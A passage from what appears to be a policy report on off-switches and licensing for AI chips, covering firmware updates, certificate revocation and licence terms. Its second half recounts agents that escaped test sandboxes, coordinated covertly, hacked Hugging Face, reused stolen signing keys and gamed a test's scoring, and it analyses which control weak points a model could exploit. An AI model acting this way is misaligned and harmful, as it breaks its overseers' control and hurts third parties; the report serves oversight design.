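A fault that crashed every machine would be obvious in the first stage, and would stop 3,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. But that stage reveals only faults that appear quickly. Microsoft's defect went unnoticed for months, and a well-made backdoor would produce no visible signs.

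PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, because PyPI removed the malicious versions within hours, but it would not have stopped the XZ or SolarWinds attacks. PyPI acknowledges that urgent security fixes need an exception. OpenAI was phasing in this kind of delay when the TanStack attack happened, but the two infected computers hadn't received it yet.

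**Rollback protection** stops an owner from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. The chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and refuses anything lower. Suppose version 7 of the firmware has a flaw in its licence check and version 8 fixes it. A chip whose minimum is still 7 will accept version 7, because its signature is valid. Only installing version 8 and raising the minimum prevents this, and an owner who benefits from the flaw has no reason to do either. Petrie warns that one flawed release could remain usable indefinitely on chips last updated before that release.

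The authoriser could refuse new licences to any chip that had not proved it was up to date. That works unless the flaw lets the chip run without a licence. Raising the minimum firmware version also rules out the easiest fix for a bad update, which is to go back to the previous version. An authoriser could wait a week or two before raising it, to see whether version 8 causes trouble, but the old flaw would remain exploitable during that time.

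**Separate approval for changes to the control** would keep the routine update process from being used to bypass it. In Petrie's firmware design, a small speed improvement and the removal of the licence check would need the same signature from the manufacturer. The licence check could instead be a separate piece of software with its own key, held by different people who use different accounts and equipment. Separate accounts matter because two approvals add little if one stolen credential can supply both, as LiteLLM's October attack shows.

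Someone also has to decide which changes count as changes to the control. CrowdStrike treated its detection files as routine content and released them through a faster process than its program code, yet one of those files caused the crash. Similarly, a change to a chip's clock or memory system could affect a licence check without changing the check's own code. The safest rule would be to use the slower process for any change to something the check depends on, but that might include most of the firmware. The authoriser's specialists would then have more reviews than they could do properly, and urgent fixes would pile up.

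## Does withdrawing permission stop the system?

Suppose the licence check has survived every update and the authoriser decides that a cluster of chips must stop. Whether the chips stop depends on how that decision reaches them. Certificate authorities have long faced this problem, because they sometimes have to withdraw a website's certificate early, for example when a thief has copied the site's key or the authority has issued the certificate by mistake.

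The expiry date on a website's certificate works like a dead-man's switch, because browsers reject the certificate after that date and the site needs a new one. The authority can also revoke the certificate earlier, but this works like a stop command, because browsers keep accepting the certificate until they learn that it has been revoked.

### How browsers check for revoked certificates

The oldest method of withdrawing a certificate is a revocation list, a signed file of the serial numbers of withdrawn certificates. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) examines a list of 1,562 certificates that Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, issued on 22 April 2026. A browser that kept its copy until the next edition was due, nine days later, could miss any revocation made in between. Downloading and searching whole lists also took too long, and browsers generally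 didn't do it before opening a page.

The next method was an online check, in which the browser sent the certificate's serial number to the authority and got back a signed answer. This slowed browsing and revealed to the authority which sites people visited. Browser makers also had to decide whether to reject the certificate when no answer came (failing closed) or accept it (failing open).

Browsers failed open, meaning they accepted a certificate when they couldn't check whether it had been revoked. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, gave the reasons in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Connections to the authority often fail for innocent reasons. For example, hotel Wi-Fi may require the user to go through a secure login page before they can reach the authority. And if browsers rejected every certificate they couldn't check, an attacker could take down many websites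 by overwhelming one authority's server.

But failing open made the check nearly useless against the attackers it was meant to stop. Anyone who can impersonate a website can usually intercept the victim's traffic and so block the check. In an earlier post, ImperialViolet (2012), Langley compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Chrome stopped making them in 2012.

Langley allowed one exception: checking a program's signature is worthwhile even if the check fails open, because someone who emails a malicious program to a stranger usually can't interfere with the stranger's internet connection. The owner of an AI chip, however, controls its network connection. If the chip kept running whenever it couldn't reach the authoriser, she could keep it running by unplugging it from the network.

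### Who revoked their certificates after Heartbleed?

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL. The flaw let anyone on the internet read parts of a vulnerable server's memory, possibly including its private key, without leaving a trace. The server's owner had to install the corrected software, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate. If the owner didn't revoke it, anyone who had stolen the key could impersonate the site until the old certificate expired.

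*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, tracked certificates for the million most popular web domains and found 107,712 whose keys might have leaked. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, owners had replaced 26.7% of these and revoked fewer than 13%. Owners had not revoked 60% of all the certificates they replaced because of Heartbleed, and some of those had expiry dates as late as 2020. About 4% of the replacements used the same key as before, so they gave no protection if that key had leaked.

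The certificate authorities seem to have been ready, since about 95% of their revocation lists were less than a day old when Zhang and colleagues downloaded them. But revocations fell every weekend, which suggests that revocation had to wait for people to act. Nobody knows how many keys thieves took, so some owners may have judged the risk too small to bother with. Still, Heartbleed was very widely publicised, and most owners of exposed certificates had not acted three weeks later.

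Revoking a certificate also doesn't ensure that a site stops using it. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) reports on 74 scans of the internet, which found that 8% of the certificates servers presented had been revoked. That figure covers revocations for any reason, not only Heartbleed. A site with a revoked certificate works normally for visitors whose browsers don't check for revocation, so its owner may never notice.

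### From revocation to expiry

The industry has largely given up on online checks. In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to make them optional and to make revocation lists compulsory, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*. Let's Encrypt was answering about 340 billion online checks a month at the start of 2025, and shut the service down that August. Its parent organisation, ISRG, had correctly reassured users in *Intent to End OCSP Service* that most software making these checks would "fail open", so losing the service wouldn't break anything. Failing open also meant that the checks gave little protection.

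Revocation lists have improved in the meantime. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes how desktop Firefox now downloads a compressed record of every revoked certificate in the public logs. The downloads total about 300 kilobytes a day, and the record updates every 12 hours. Because Firefox checks certificates against its own copy, an attacker can't defeat the check by blocking a single request. Chrome, the most widely used browser, receives a selected list of about 1% of all revocations.

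The bigger change is that certificates will expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted 29 to 0, with five abstentions, to shorten the maximum life of a web certificate in steps. According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, the limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) calls it "untenable" to rely on revocation alone, partly because several parties have to act before a revocation takes effect. Expiry needs only a browser with a working clock. If a thief steals a key at a random moment and nobody acts on the revocation, the certificate stays usable for an average of 199 days under the old limit and 23.5 days under the 2029 limit.

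Web certificates are thus moving towards the dead-man's switch that Petrie chose for chips. The web's experience supports that choice and also shows what happens when an authority has to cut off customers who depend on it.

### When customers would lose service

In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, found that it had left an underscore out of a code that customers used to prove they controlled their domains. Under the industry's rules, it had 24 hours to revoke the 83,267 affected certificates. *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's public incident report, describes what followed.

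DigiCert warned its customers and at first refused all requests for more time. Some customers mistook the warning for a phishing email, and most couldn't replace their certificates within a day. Operators of critical infrastructure said they would lose service. One customer went to court, and a judge temporarily barred the revocation about three and a half hours before the deadline. Within an hour, DigiCert had extended the deadline to five days.

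DigiCert meant to give the extra time only to customers in exceptional circumstances. So many customers claimed to qualify that the staff couldn't review the claims, and DigiCert let everyone who hadn't finished wait until the fifth day. Chrome's representatives said they had no authority to grant exceptions but agreed that the threat to critical infrastructure was real. Another participant in the discussion argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. This would have met the deadline, but customers would have discovered the problem when their services failed.

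The incident report mentions no misuse of the certificates, so delaying revocation was fairly easy to defend. DigiCert might have acted faster against a known thief. An AI authoriser will often have to decide before it knows how serious the danger is, and by then it will have heard from the hospitals that a shutdown would disrupt.

In 2025, a typing error in a Microsoft policy document meant that about 75 million unexpired certificates technically broke the rules, and Microsoft had five days to revoke them. Microsoft PKI Services, the company's certificate authority, said that revoking them all at once would produce lists of over 600 megabytes, too large for some software to process. That could have disrupted sites with compliant certificates, so it revoked the affected ones in batches. By late August it had revoked 7.6 million, while 36.9 million had expired. The error was harmless, but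 the episode showed that Microsoft's revocation system couldn't handle a withdrawal on that scale. Stop commands for AI chips would need testing at full load for the same reason.

Mass revocation can go well. In July 2026 the Greek authority HARICA (2026) revoked 63,525 certificates in 17 minutes, within its five-day limit. It had spent the preceding days issuing replacements, many of them automatically. Customers lost little because each could get an equivalent certificate before the old one stopped working. An authoriser that shuts down an AI model because it is dangerous can't offer the same model as a replacement. It could require hospitals and other essential users to keep an older, approved model ready, though somebody would have to pay for that model and test it regularly.

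*PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (Szalachowski, Chuat and Perrig, 2016) described the extreme case as "too big to be revoked". In March 2013, 26% of all valid web certificates depended on a single GoDaddy signing key. If someone had stolen that key, revoking its certificate would have made about a quarter of secure websites unavailable or triggered security warnings on them. In 2011, attackers broke into two certificate authorities, DigiNotar and Comodo. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar, the smaller one, but kept trusting Comodo, which was the market leader by 2015. Dropping Comodo would have hurt many more people, but size wasn't the only difference, since Comodo's attacker obtained far fewer false certificates.

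Szalachowski and colleagues proposed recording the time of every certificate in a public log, so that browsers could reject those issued after a theft and keep accepting the older ones. This works because good and bad certificates are separate objects. But if one AI model schedules operations and screens payments while also helping someone attack a power company, there may be no way to withdraw it from the attacker alone. A shutdown does more harm when more depends on the model, so an authoriser will want to be more certain before ordering one.

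### How long should an AI licence last?

Licence terms can be compared with some simple arithmetic. Petrie's security block counts operations, but suppose for simplicity that a licence lasts a fixed time. If the authoriser withdraws permission at a random moment, a chip has half its term left on average. With $N$ chips and a term of $T$ days, the unwanted running comes to

$$\frac{N\,T}{2}\ \text{chip-days}.$$

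For 10,000 chips on 30-day licences, that is 150,000 chip-days. On one-day licences it is 5,000.

Shorter licence terms leave less time to repair the authoriser when it breaks down. The table assumes that licences expire evenly over time and that every chip renews at the last moment.

| Licence term | Average running after withdrawal | Chips stopped by a one-day outage | Work lost in a three-day outage |
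|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 150,000 chip-days | 333 | 1,500 chip-days |
| 7 days | 35,000 chip-days | 1,429 | 6,429 chip-days |
| 1 day | 5,000 chip-days | 10,000 | 25,000 chip-days |

Shortening the licence term from 30 days to seven is a better trade-off than shortening it from seven days to one. The first change removes 115,000 chip-days of unwanted running and adds about 4,900 chip-days of lost work in a three-day outage. The second removes another 30,000 chip-days of unwanted running but adds about 18,600 chip-days of lost work. With one-day licences, any outage longer than a day stops every chip.

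The average delay also doesn't show whether a withdrawal will stop a particular training run. Suppose a dangerous run needs ten more days and all its chips' licences expire on the same date. If licences last 30 days, a withdrawal at a random moment has a two-in-three chance of coming too late, whereas with seven-day licences it always comes in time.

Early renewal gives some protection against outages, but it lets chips run longer after permission is withdrawn. If every chip renews when it has $r$ days left, and renewal restores the full term $T$, the average time left after a withdrawal rises from $T/2$ to $(T+r)/2$. Chips that renew seven-day licences with four days left would keep running through any outage of up to four days, but unwanted running would rise from 35,000 to 55,000 chip-days. If the licence counts operations, as Petrie's block does, a chip working at half speed would make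 a one-day licence last two days.

Authorisers do have outages, and some are deliberate. On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates after finding that some of its higher-level certificates broke an industry rule (Let's Encrypt, *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU*, 2026). It soon resumed, and because its usual certificates lasted 90 days, a site that renewed in good time would hardly have been affected. An authoriser that issued one-day licences and halted to investigate a suspected key theft would have only a few hours before its customers began to lose the use of their chips.

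### Who will want longer terms?

Chip owners will want longer licence terms, because each renewal could go wrong. Cloud companies that promise uninterrupted service will want them most. Owners of data centres cut off from the internet for security will also want fewer renewals, because each request for licences would send data out of the building. Petrie estimates about ten kilobytes per request, and acknowledges that this may worry owners who fear leaks.

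There is also some engineering pressure towards longer licences. Petrie suggests monthly licences for the blocks that use no cryptography, because each licence reveals 50 of the block's 10,000 secret bits. About 100 licences over five years would use up half of them. Daily licences would need a much larger store of secret bits. If the chip needed both types of block to run, the cryptographic blocks, with daily licences, would still stop it promptly, but only while their cryptography held.

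The authoriser may also come to want longer terms. An outage that idles a hospital's chips makes the news, and people know whom to blame, whereas a dangerous run that continues for two extra weeks may never be discovered. If outages happen every year and withdrawals once a decade, short terms will seem to do only harm in nine years out of ten.

Microsoft's plan for its own certificates shows how exceptions accumulate. Microsoft set a default life of 47 days from March 2026, but let customers ask for up to 200. It expected customers with about 65% of the certificates to accept the default promptly, and the rest to need six to 18 months. Some of these slower customers didn't know in advance how long their computing jobs would run, and others depended on suppliers who had to change first.

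Yet the Forum voted to shorten certificate lifetimes, and no certificate authority opposed the change. Apple proposed it, and all four browser makers that voted supported it. Browser makers decide which certificates their browsers accept, so they have strong influence over the authorities. An AI authoriser would be under less pressure to lengthen its terms if the maximum were set by a separate body that doesn't sell chips or answer to their owners. Automatic renewal would also help, although a machine would then keep renewing permission until somebody stopped it.

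### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

An authoriser that is afraid to shut down a hospital might still be willing to slow down a suspicious cluster. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists "compute caps on unattested workloads" among possible controls. These would limit how much work a chip could do unless it proved that it was running approved software. A mistaken cap does less damage than a mistaken shutdown, so the authoriser can impose a cap earlier and on weaker evidence. A cap also makes an outage less disruptive, because chips that lose contact can slow down before they stop.

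A cap works best against large training runs. If 10,000 chips drop to a tenth of their speed, a run with ten days left will take 100 days, which gives investigators time to find out what it is. A cap does much less against a model that is already trained. The slowed cluster would still do the work of 1,000 chips, and a harmful task might need only a few. An authoriser that can impose a cap might also keep choosing it when it should order a full stop.

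### Getting the order to the right place

Withdrawing a chip's licence is only one way to stop an AI system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, CSET, November 2026) describes points where a system can be shut down, from the hardware and its power supply to the software and the network. Whoever controls a given point may not be the company that developed the model. Each point allows narrow or broad action. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

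The right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model through an ordinary account, the developer can restrict that account's access. Withdrawing the data centre's licences would be slower and cut off every other customer. If an AI agent has escaped from its test environment without the developer knowing, there may be no account to close. Feldgoise and colleagues expect such a case to need several broader measures at once, and more coordination among the people who control them.

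Whoever issues the order therefore needs to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to reach them. Legislators have recently proposed letting officials order a shutdown, but such an order is of little use if it goes to a developer whose model is running on somebody else's chips. Finding the right person can also take too long, as Bangladesh Bank discovered when it tried to reach the New York Fed on a weekend.

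Under Petrie's main design, a licence authoriser knows which chips it has licensed but not what they are running. If told to stop a certain model, it might have to choose between stopping every chip that could be running the model and waiting for the cloud companies to search their records. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for specific models or approved work. The authoriser could then target shutdowns more precisely, if chips could reliably distinguish one model from another.

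Somebody must then confirm that the incident has ended. With a dead-man's switch, the authoriser can at least calculate when the last valid licence will expire and the licensed chips should stop, but the model may still be running elsewhere.

### Copies and chips outside the gate

A licence check is part of a chip, but a model is a file that someone can copy to a chip without the check. That chip can run the model without permission, so the authoriser has nothing to withdraw. Stopping the original chips doesn't delete the copy. It also doesn't undo a finished training run, because the trained model stays on disk after the chips go idle.

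Many models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters for anybody to download. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, held more than two million by 2025, and that free programs run compressed versions on consumer hardware. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies. After a secret model is stolen, the gate offers some protection only if the thief needs licensed chips to run the copy.

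The largest models still need a lot of hardware, so controls on new chips would limit how widely a thief could run one. That limit weakens as computing gets cheaper. Gomes cites a finding that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. A model that needs a licensed data centre when the authoriser first approves it may run on a few unlicensed machines before it is replaced.

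Older chips without an off-switch are a separate gap. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip had an off-switch from some starting date, the older chips would supply half of the total after ten months, an eighth after 30 and under 2% after five years. But they would remain until they wore out or their owners scrapped them. After five years, they could still run anything they could run on the starting date, and better software might let them run more.

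## Which weak points could a capable model exploit?

A model with a working login doesn't need to forge a signature. AI companies let their models write code, run tests and administer machines, all of which require credentials. An authoriser that used models for similar jobs would give them access too, perhaps to the source code of the licence check or to the queue of requests awaiting approval. A control's exposure therefore depends partly on how much access its owner has given to models.

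### How much access do models already have?

Models now write most of the new code at several leading AI companies. At Google, the share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review that code. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 AI had generated over 80% of the code merged into its production systems (PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*).

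Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to a figure the laboratory gave in October. About one change in eight needed neither. DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more positive in an interview published on 29 November, when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). Both statements can be true, since a model can speed up work that people still direct.

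These percentages measure who wrote the code, not what each author was permitted to do. A model may write thousands of changes without permission to merge any of them, and a model that writes no code may still run the servers. Google DeepMind now treats capable agents as potential insider threats in its security planning, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026).

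### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. The two main accounts of the incident are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

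OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet, but they could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages, using a login OpenAI had given them all.

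Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass, and some found that they could leave each other messages on the package server using only the ordinary permissions for installing software. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, about 1,200 joined this message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), when the board's founder was running low on its computing budget, it handed its work to a successor with a larger one. The successor then assigned jobs to other agents.

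The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Early coverage described an attempt to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. The test generated its answers with a standard cryptographic function, and the secret value had apparently been left at its default. The agents still attacked because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

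OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. The investigators' account seems better supported here because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, though they had to have AI models do much of the reading.

The agents got into Hugging Face by exploiting flaws in the site's systems and using users' credentials that were already exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the processes that serve datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials. They went from one such process to administrative access on several groups of machines in under 13 hours. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* counts roughly 17,600 actions over five days, or about one every 25 seconds. The agents also used four accounts on other public services.

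### Who noticed, and when?

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's staff to their own agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

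There had been earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents brought down the package server, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

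OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any of these points. The leaders handling incidents didn't yet know the agents were organising, so they treated each alarm as a fault to repair.

### The events of 19 July

The activity that triggered the final alert took place on OpenAI's own research systems and was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Agents in one test took control of the machine they were running on and moved to others. In another run that day, agents built on a different unreleased model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left where others could read it. They used it to issue themselves valid administrator's passes to the package server.

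The agents also gained administrator rights over a cluster of OpenAI's research machines and obtained tokens for several internal services, including the one that stores the company's secrets. Some of their changes may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet. In a later statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI said that five agents were involved and that they had also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

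These events were outside the scope of the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues, so the public account comes from OpenAI alone. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They also could not query the research model that did most of the hacking. Commenters on the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to calling such an inquiry independent. The investigators state that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. The basic facts of the break-in still look reliable, because Hugging Face saw it from the other side.

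### What the incidents leave open

The keys the agents took belonged to ordinary software services, and software could read them. Neither account describes agents taking a signing key kept offline or in a hardware security module, or defeating a cryptographic shutdown control.

OpenAI was also able to stop the agents once it decided to. It halted the active tests around 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of research models. It found one more version still running on 29 July.

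The agents lacked the instructions and monitoring that customers' versions have. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production set-up could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. This is a large reduction in how often agents try to attack, but it doesn't measure what they can do. A single agent carried out the main chain of actions against Hugging Face, so even a rare willingness to attack could be enough to cause an incident when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

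METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What do hacking tests add?

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, over many attempts. Models had therefore solved the other 700, or 78%, at least once. One model with one attempt at each task would solve fewer. Some of the 198 are probably impossible for anybody. OpenAI gives no score for human experts on the same tasks, so we can't tell from this result whether the models are better than a good security researcher. The 78% is also unreliable because agents can produce correct answers without doing the work.

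METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports a clear change in the pace of finding software vulnerabilities and in the pace of mathematical discovery. It reports no comparable change in seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including those for a chess program and file compression. Finding vulnerabilities faster helps an attacker more than faster compression does. It also helps defenders, provided they find the flaws first and can install the repairs.

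For an authoriser, the July break-in is stronger evidence than either, because the agents, without human direction, found previously unknown flaws in a commercial product and exploited weaknesses in a live website.

### Six weak points compared

In the table, "working systems" means computers in real use, although the July agents were taking a test with safeguards off. None of the evidence comes from an AI licensing scheme, because nobody has deployed one.

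| Weak point | Access a model would need | Evidence so far | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key custody | A machine that stores a key or can request signatures | Working systems, but only for keys held in ordinary software | Physical: keys kept offline |
| Hardware | A person or robot to handle the chip | Argument only | Physical: the chip itself |
| Signers | A part in preparing what signers read | A misleading AI summary in a real inquiry; no known bad signature | Institutional: people who check the original |
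| Staff | A way to contact the people who reset access | Persuasion tests | Institutional: in-person checks |
| Updates | Permission to propose, approve or publish code | Tampering on working systems; no known installation | Institutional: separate review and approval |
| Revocation | None, if the model is already running | Slow human responses on working systems | Both: expiring licences, and power that people can cut |

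### Keys and chips

The July incidents showed that agents can find signing keys in software, recognise what they are for and use them. They did this at OpenAI, and they also downloaded a private file using a pass forged with Hugging Face's signing material. The signature algorithms worked as intended throughout.

On 19 July, agents reused a key that other agents, built on a different model, had stolen days earlier. OpenAI could have shut down every agent involved in the theft and the key would still have worked. An authoriser that finds an agent near its keys should therefore replace the keys as well as stop the agent.

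A key inside a security module would be harder to copy, but an intruder who controlled the servers around DigiNotar's module was still able to sign with it. There is no public case of a model doing the same. An offline root key is safer still, because a model has no connection to it and people must enter a room to use it. The working keys that sign everyday licences would still depend on ordinary computer security.

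Hardware attacks are much harder for a model acting alone. The 2025 attacks on trusted processors required a person with equipment at the server. A model could give expert advice to an owner who already had physical access to the chip, but the owner would then be the adversary.

The July agents escaped from environments on OpenAI's machines that were isolated by software. This gives some support to Wang and colleagues, who insist that the AI and the module that checks its commands run on physically separate devices. If the two share a machine, a flaw in the machine's software could let the model reach the module.

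### Signers and staff

A model that summarises requests for key holders can mislead them, deliberately or by mistake. In one example from the Hugging Face inquiry, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a draft change to a private code repository with an inaccurate, innocent-sounding description, but nobody merged it.

The investigators had an AI model summarise the agent's transcript, but the summary did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. They asked another model to review the episode, and its review suggested that the first model might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. According to a passage quoted on the report's LessWrong page, the investigators saw no sign that either model had deliberately understated the deception.

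These readers were experts looking for misbehaviour, and they caught the error because they went back to the evidence. A key holder with forty requests to approve in a morning would probably rely on the summary. The barrier to this is institutional. Somebody has to read the original, and the authoriser has to leave enough time for it. An authoriser could also plant a few requests with known faults among the real ones and measure how often the summaries omit the fault and the signers approve anyway.

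There is less evidence about staff. Models do about as well as motivated people in persuasion experiments, but no experiment covered here had a model try to talk a trained worker into resetting a key holder's access. The agents in July apparently considered deceiving people, since a commenter on the same page thanked one of them for vetoing a plan that involved social engineering. The commenter says the same agent discovered the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded a malicious dataset, so its restraint about social engineering is a poor basis for a control.

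A model used inside a company may persuade staff more easily than an outside caller could, because its messages arrive through the company's own systems and staff are used to acting on them. An authoriser could forbid its models to request changes to anyone's access, and require key holders to appear in person to get a new signing device. Staff can break either rule, but the second is more reliable because pretending that a key holder appeared in person is a more deliberate violation than accepting a plausible message.

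### Updates and revocation

Of the six weak points, the update channel is the one where a model's ordinary work brings it closest to the control. A model that maintains the licence check needs permission to change it, so it could weaken the check without anyone breaking in. If reviewers miss the change, the publisher will sign it with the rest of the update.

Agents have already tampered with software on its way to other machines. In July, OpenAI found that agents had replaced a trusted software image on its package server with their own. It found no evidence that any machine had run the substitute. A signature check on the image would probably have helped, but it wouldn't protect against a bad change that a model wrote as part of its assigned work.

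Human review is the main barrier, and DeepMind's October figure allows a rough estimate of the load. If a developer merged 10,000 changes a month (an invented number) and 12% needed no human steering or contribution, that would be 1,200 changes. If one in a hundred of those affected something the licence check depends on, there would be 12 to review each month, which two engineers could read properly. Identifying those 12 would be harder, especially if the model labels its own changes as routine. The authoriser would do better to set the list of protected files in advance and have the merging system refuse any change to them without two human approvals.

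Accidental bugs deserve as much attention as sabotage. A model that writes most of the code will also introduce most of the bugs, and a bug can make a licence check fail just as sabotage can.

Revocation is different because a model that is already running can benefit from a slow response without any new access. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI stopped the tests about 12 days later. A dead-man's switch might not have stopped the tests sooner, because it forces staff to decide whether to continue but doesn't give them the information to decide well. If the tests had needed new permission each day, somebody would have had to refuse it, and the staff who looked at the alarms in June and early July judged that the tests could continue.

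Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a more ordinary form of revocation. The company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. When OpenAI called on 20 July, two of the credentials OpenAI had found no longer worked. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, a sensible change because the agents first ran commands on its systems on a Saturday.

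A model could also survive a shutdown by copying itself to chips outside the gate. OpenAI's list of what the agents took from Hugging Face includes code, data and credentials but no copies of a model, so the break-in isn't evidence that a model can do this.

### Do scale, speed and patience change the odds?

Anderson's bank thieves had limited time and skill, and mostly ignored difficult attacks because easy ones paid well enough. The July agents had fewer constraints. They tried many approaches at once and shared the results, so hundreds of agents could use what one found by luck. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board. A group of agents could find it worthwhile to make a few thousand attempts on a weakness that a human attacker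 would find too tedious to pursue.

Attacking at scale also makes detection more likely. Heavy traffic crashed the package server and exposed the agents' control of it. Thousands of attempts against a signing service should be easy to notice if someone with the authority to act is monitoring it.

The best argument that barriers still hold is that some of them don't depend on the attacker's intelligence. Luuk models an agent that searches for productive ideas. An agent of intelligence $\beta$, on a scale from 0 to 1, picks a productive one with probability

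$$\pi(\beta)=\beta+(1-\beta)\,r,$$

where $r$ is the share of available ideas that are productive. If half of them are, an agent with $\beta=0.9$ succeeds 95% of the time and one with $\beta=0.1$ succeeds 55% of the time, an advantage of only 1.7 to 1. If one idea in a hundred is productive, the advantage rises to about 8 to 1. It can never exceed 9 to 1, the ratio of the two values of $\beta$.

Applying the model to security stretches it a little, but it suggests that a very capable attacker has the least advantage over an ordinary one when a system is badly defended, because anybody can break in. The advantage is largest where few attempts would work. Fixing the old, easy weaknesses is still worthwhile, but it makes the attacker's skill matter more.

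The time each test takes also limits the attacker. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect searcher needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one, though the two simulated problems also differed in other ways. Luuk concludes that designers should make important actions require physical steps, and concedes that purely digital systems offer much weaker protection.

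The simulations follow one agent at a time, but hundreds worked in parallel in July. Parallel work can shorten a search even if no single test gets faster. It doesn't speed up a key ceremony, because there is only one room and one set of key holders.

Luuk also describes a case he calls "disaster waiting to happen", in which something powerful already exists behind a narrow authorisation boundary. An attacker needs no new discovery, so the slow pace of experiments provides no protection and security depends entirely on the boundary. A licence-signing key is one example. Keeping it offline makes the boundary physical on the few occasions each year when people use the key. But daily decisions about which licences to issue would still pass through networked machines, and an authoriser may well want a model to help run those machines.

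## Which weak points could a developer or a government exploit?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to escape from a test and steal credentials. A model's developer starts with the access those agents were looking for. The developer usually runs the system and, unless someone arranges otherwise, also holds the keys, writes the updates and supplies the evidence that it has obeyed the rules.

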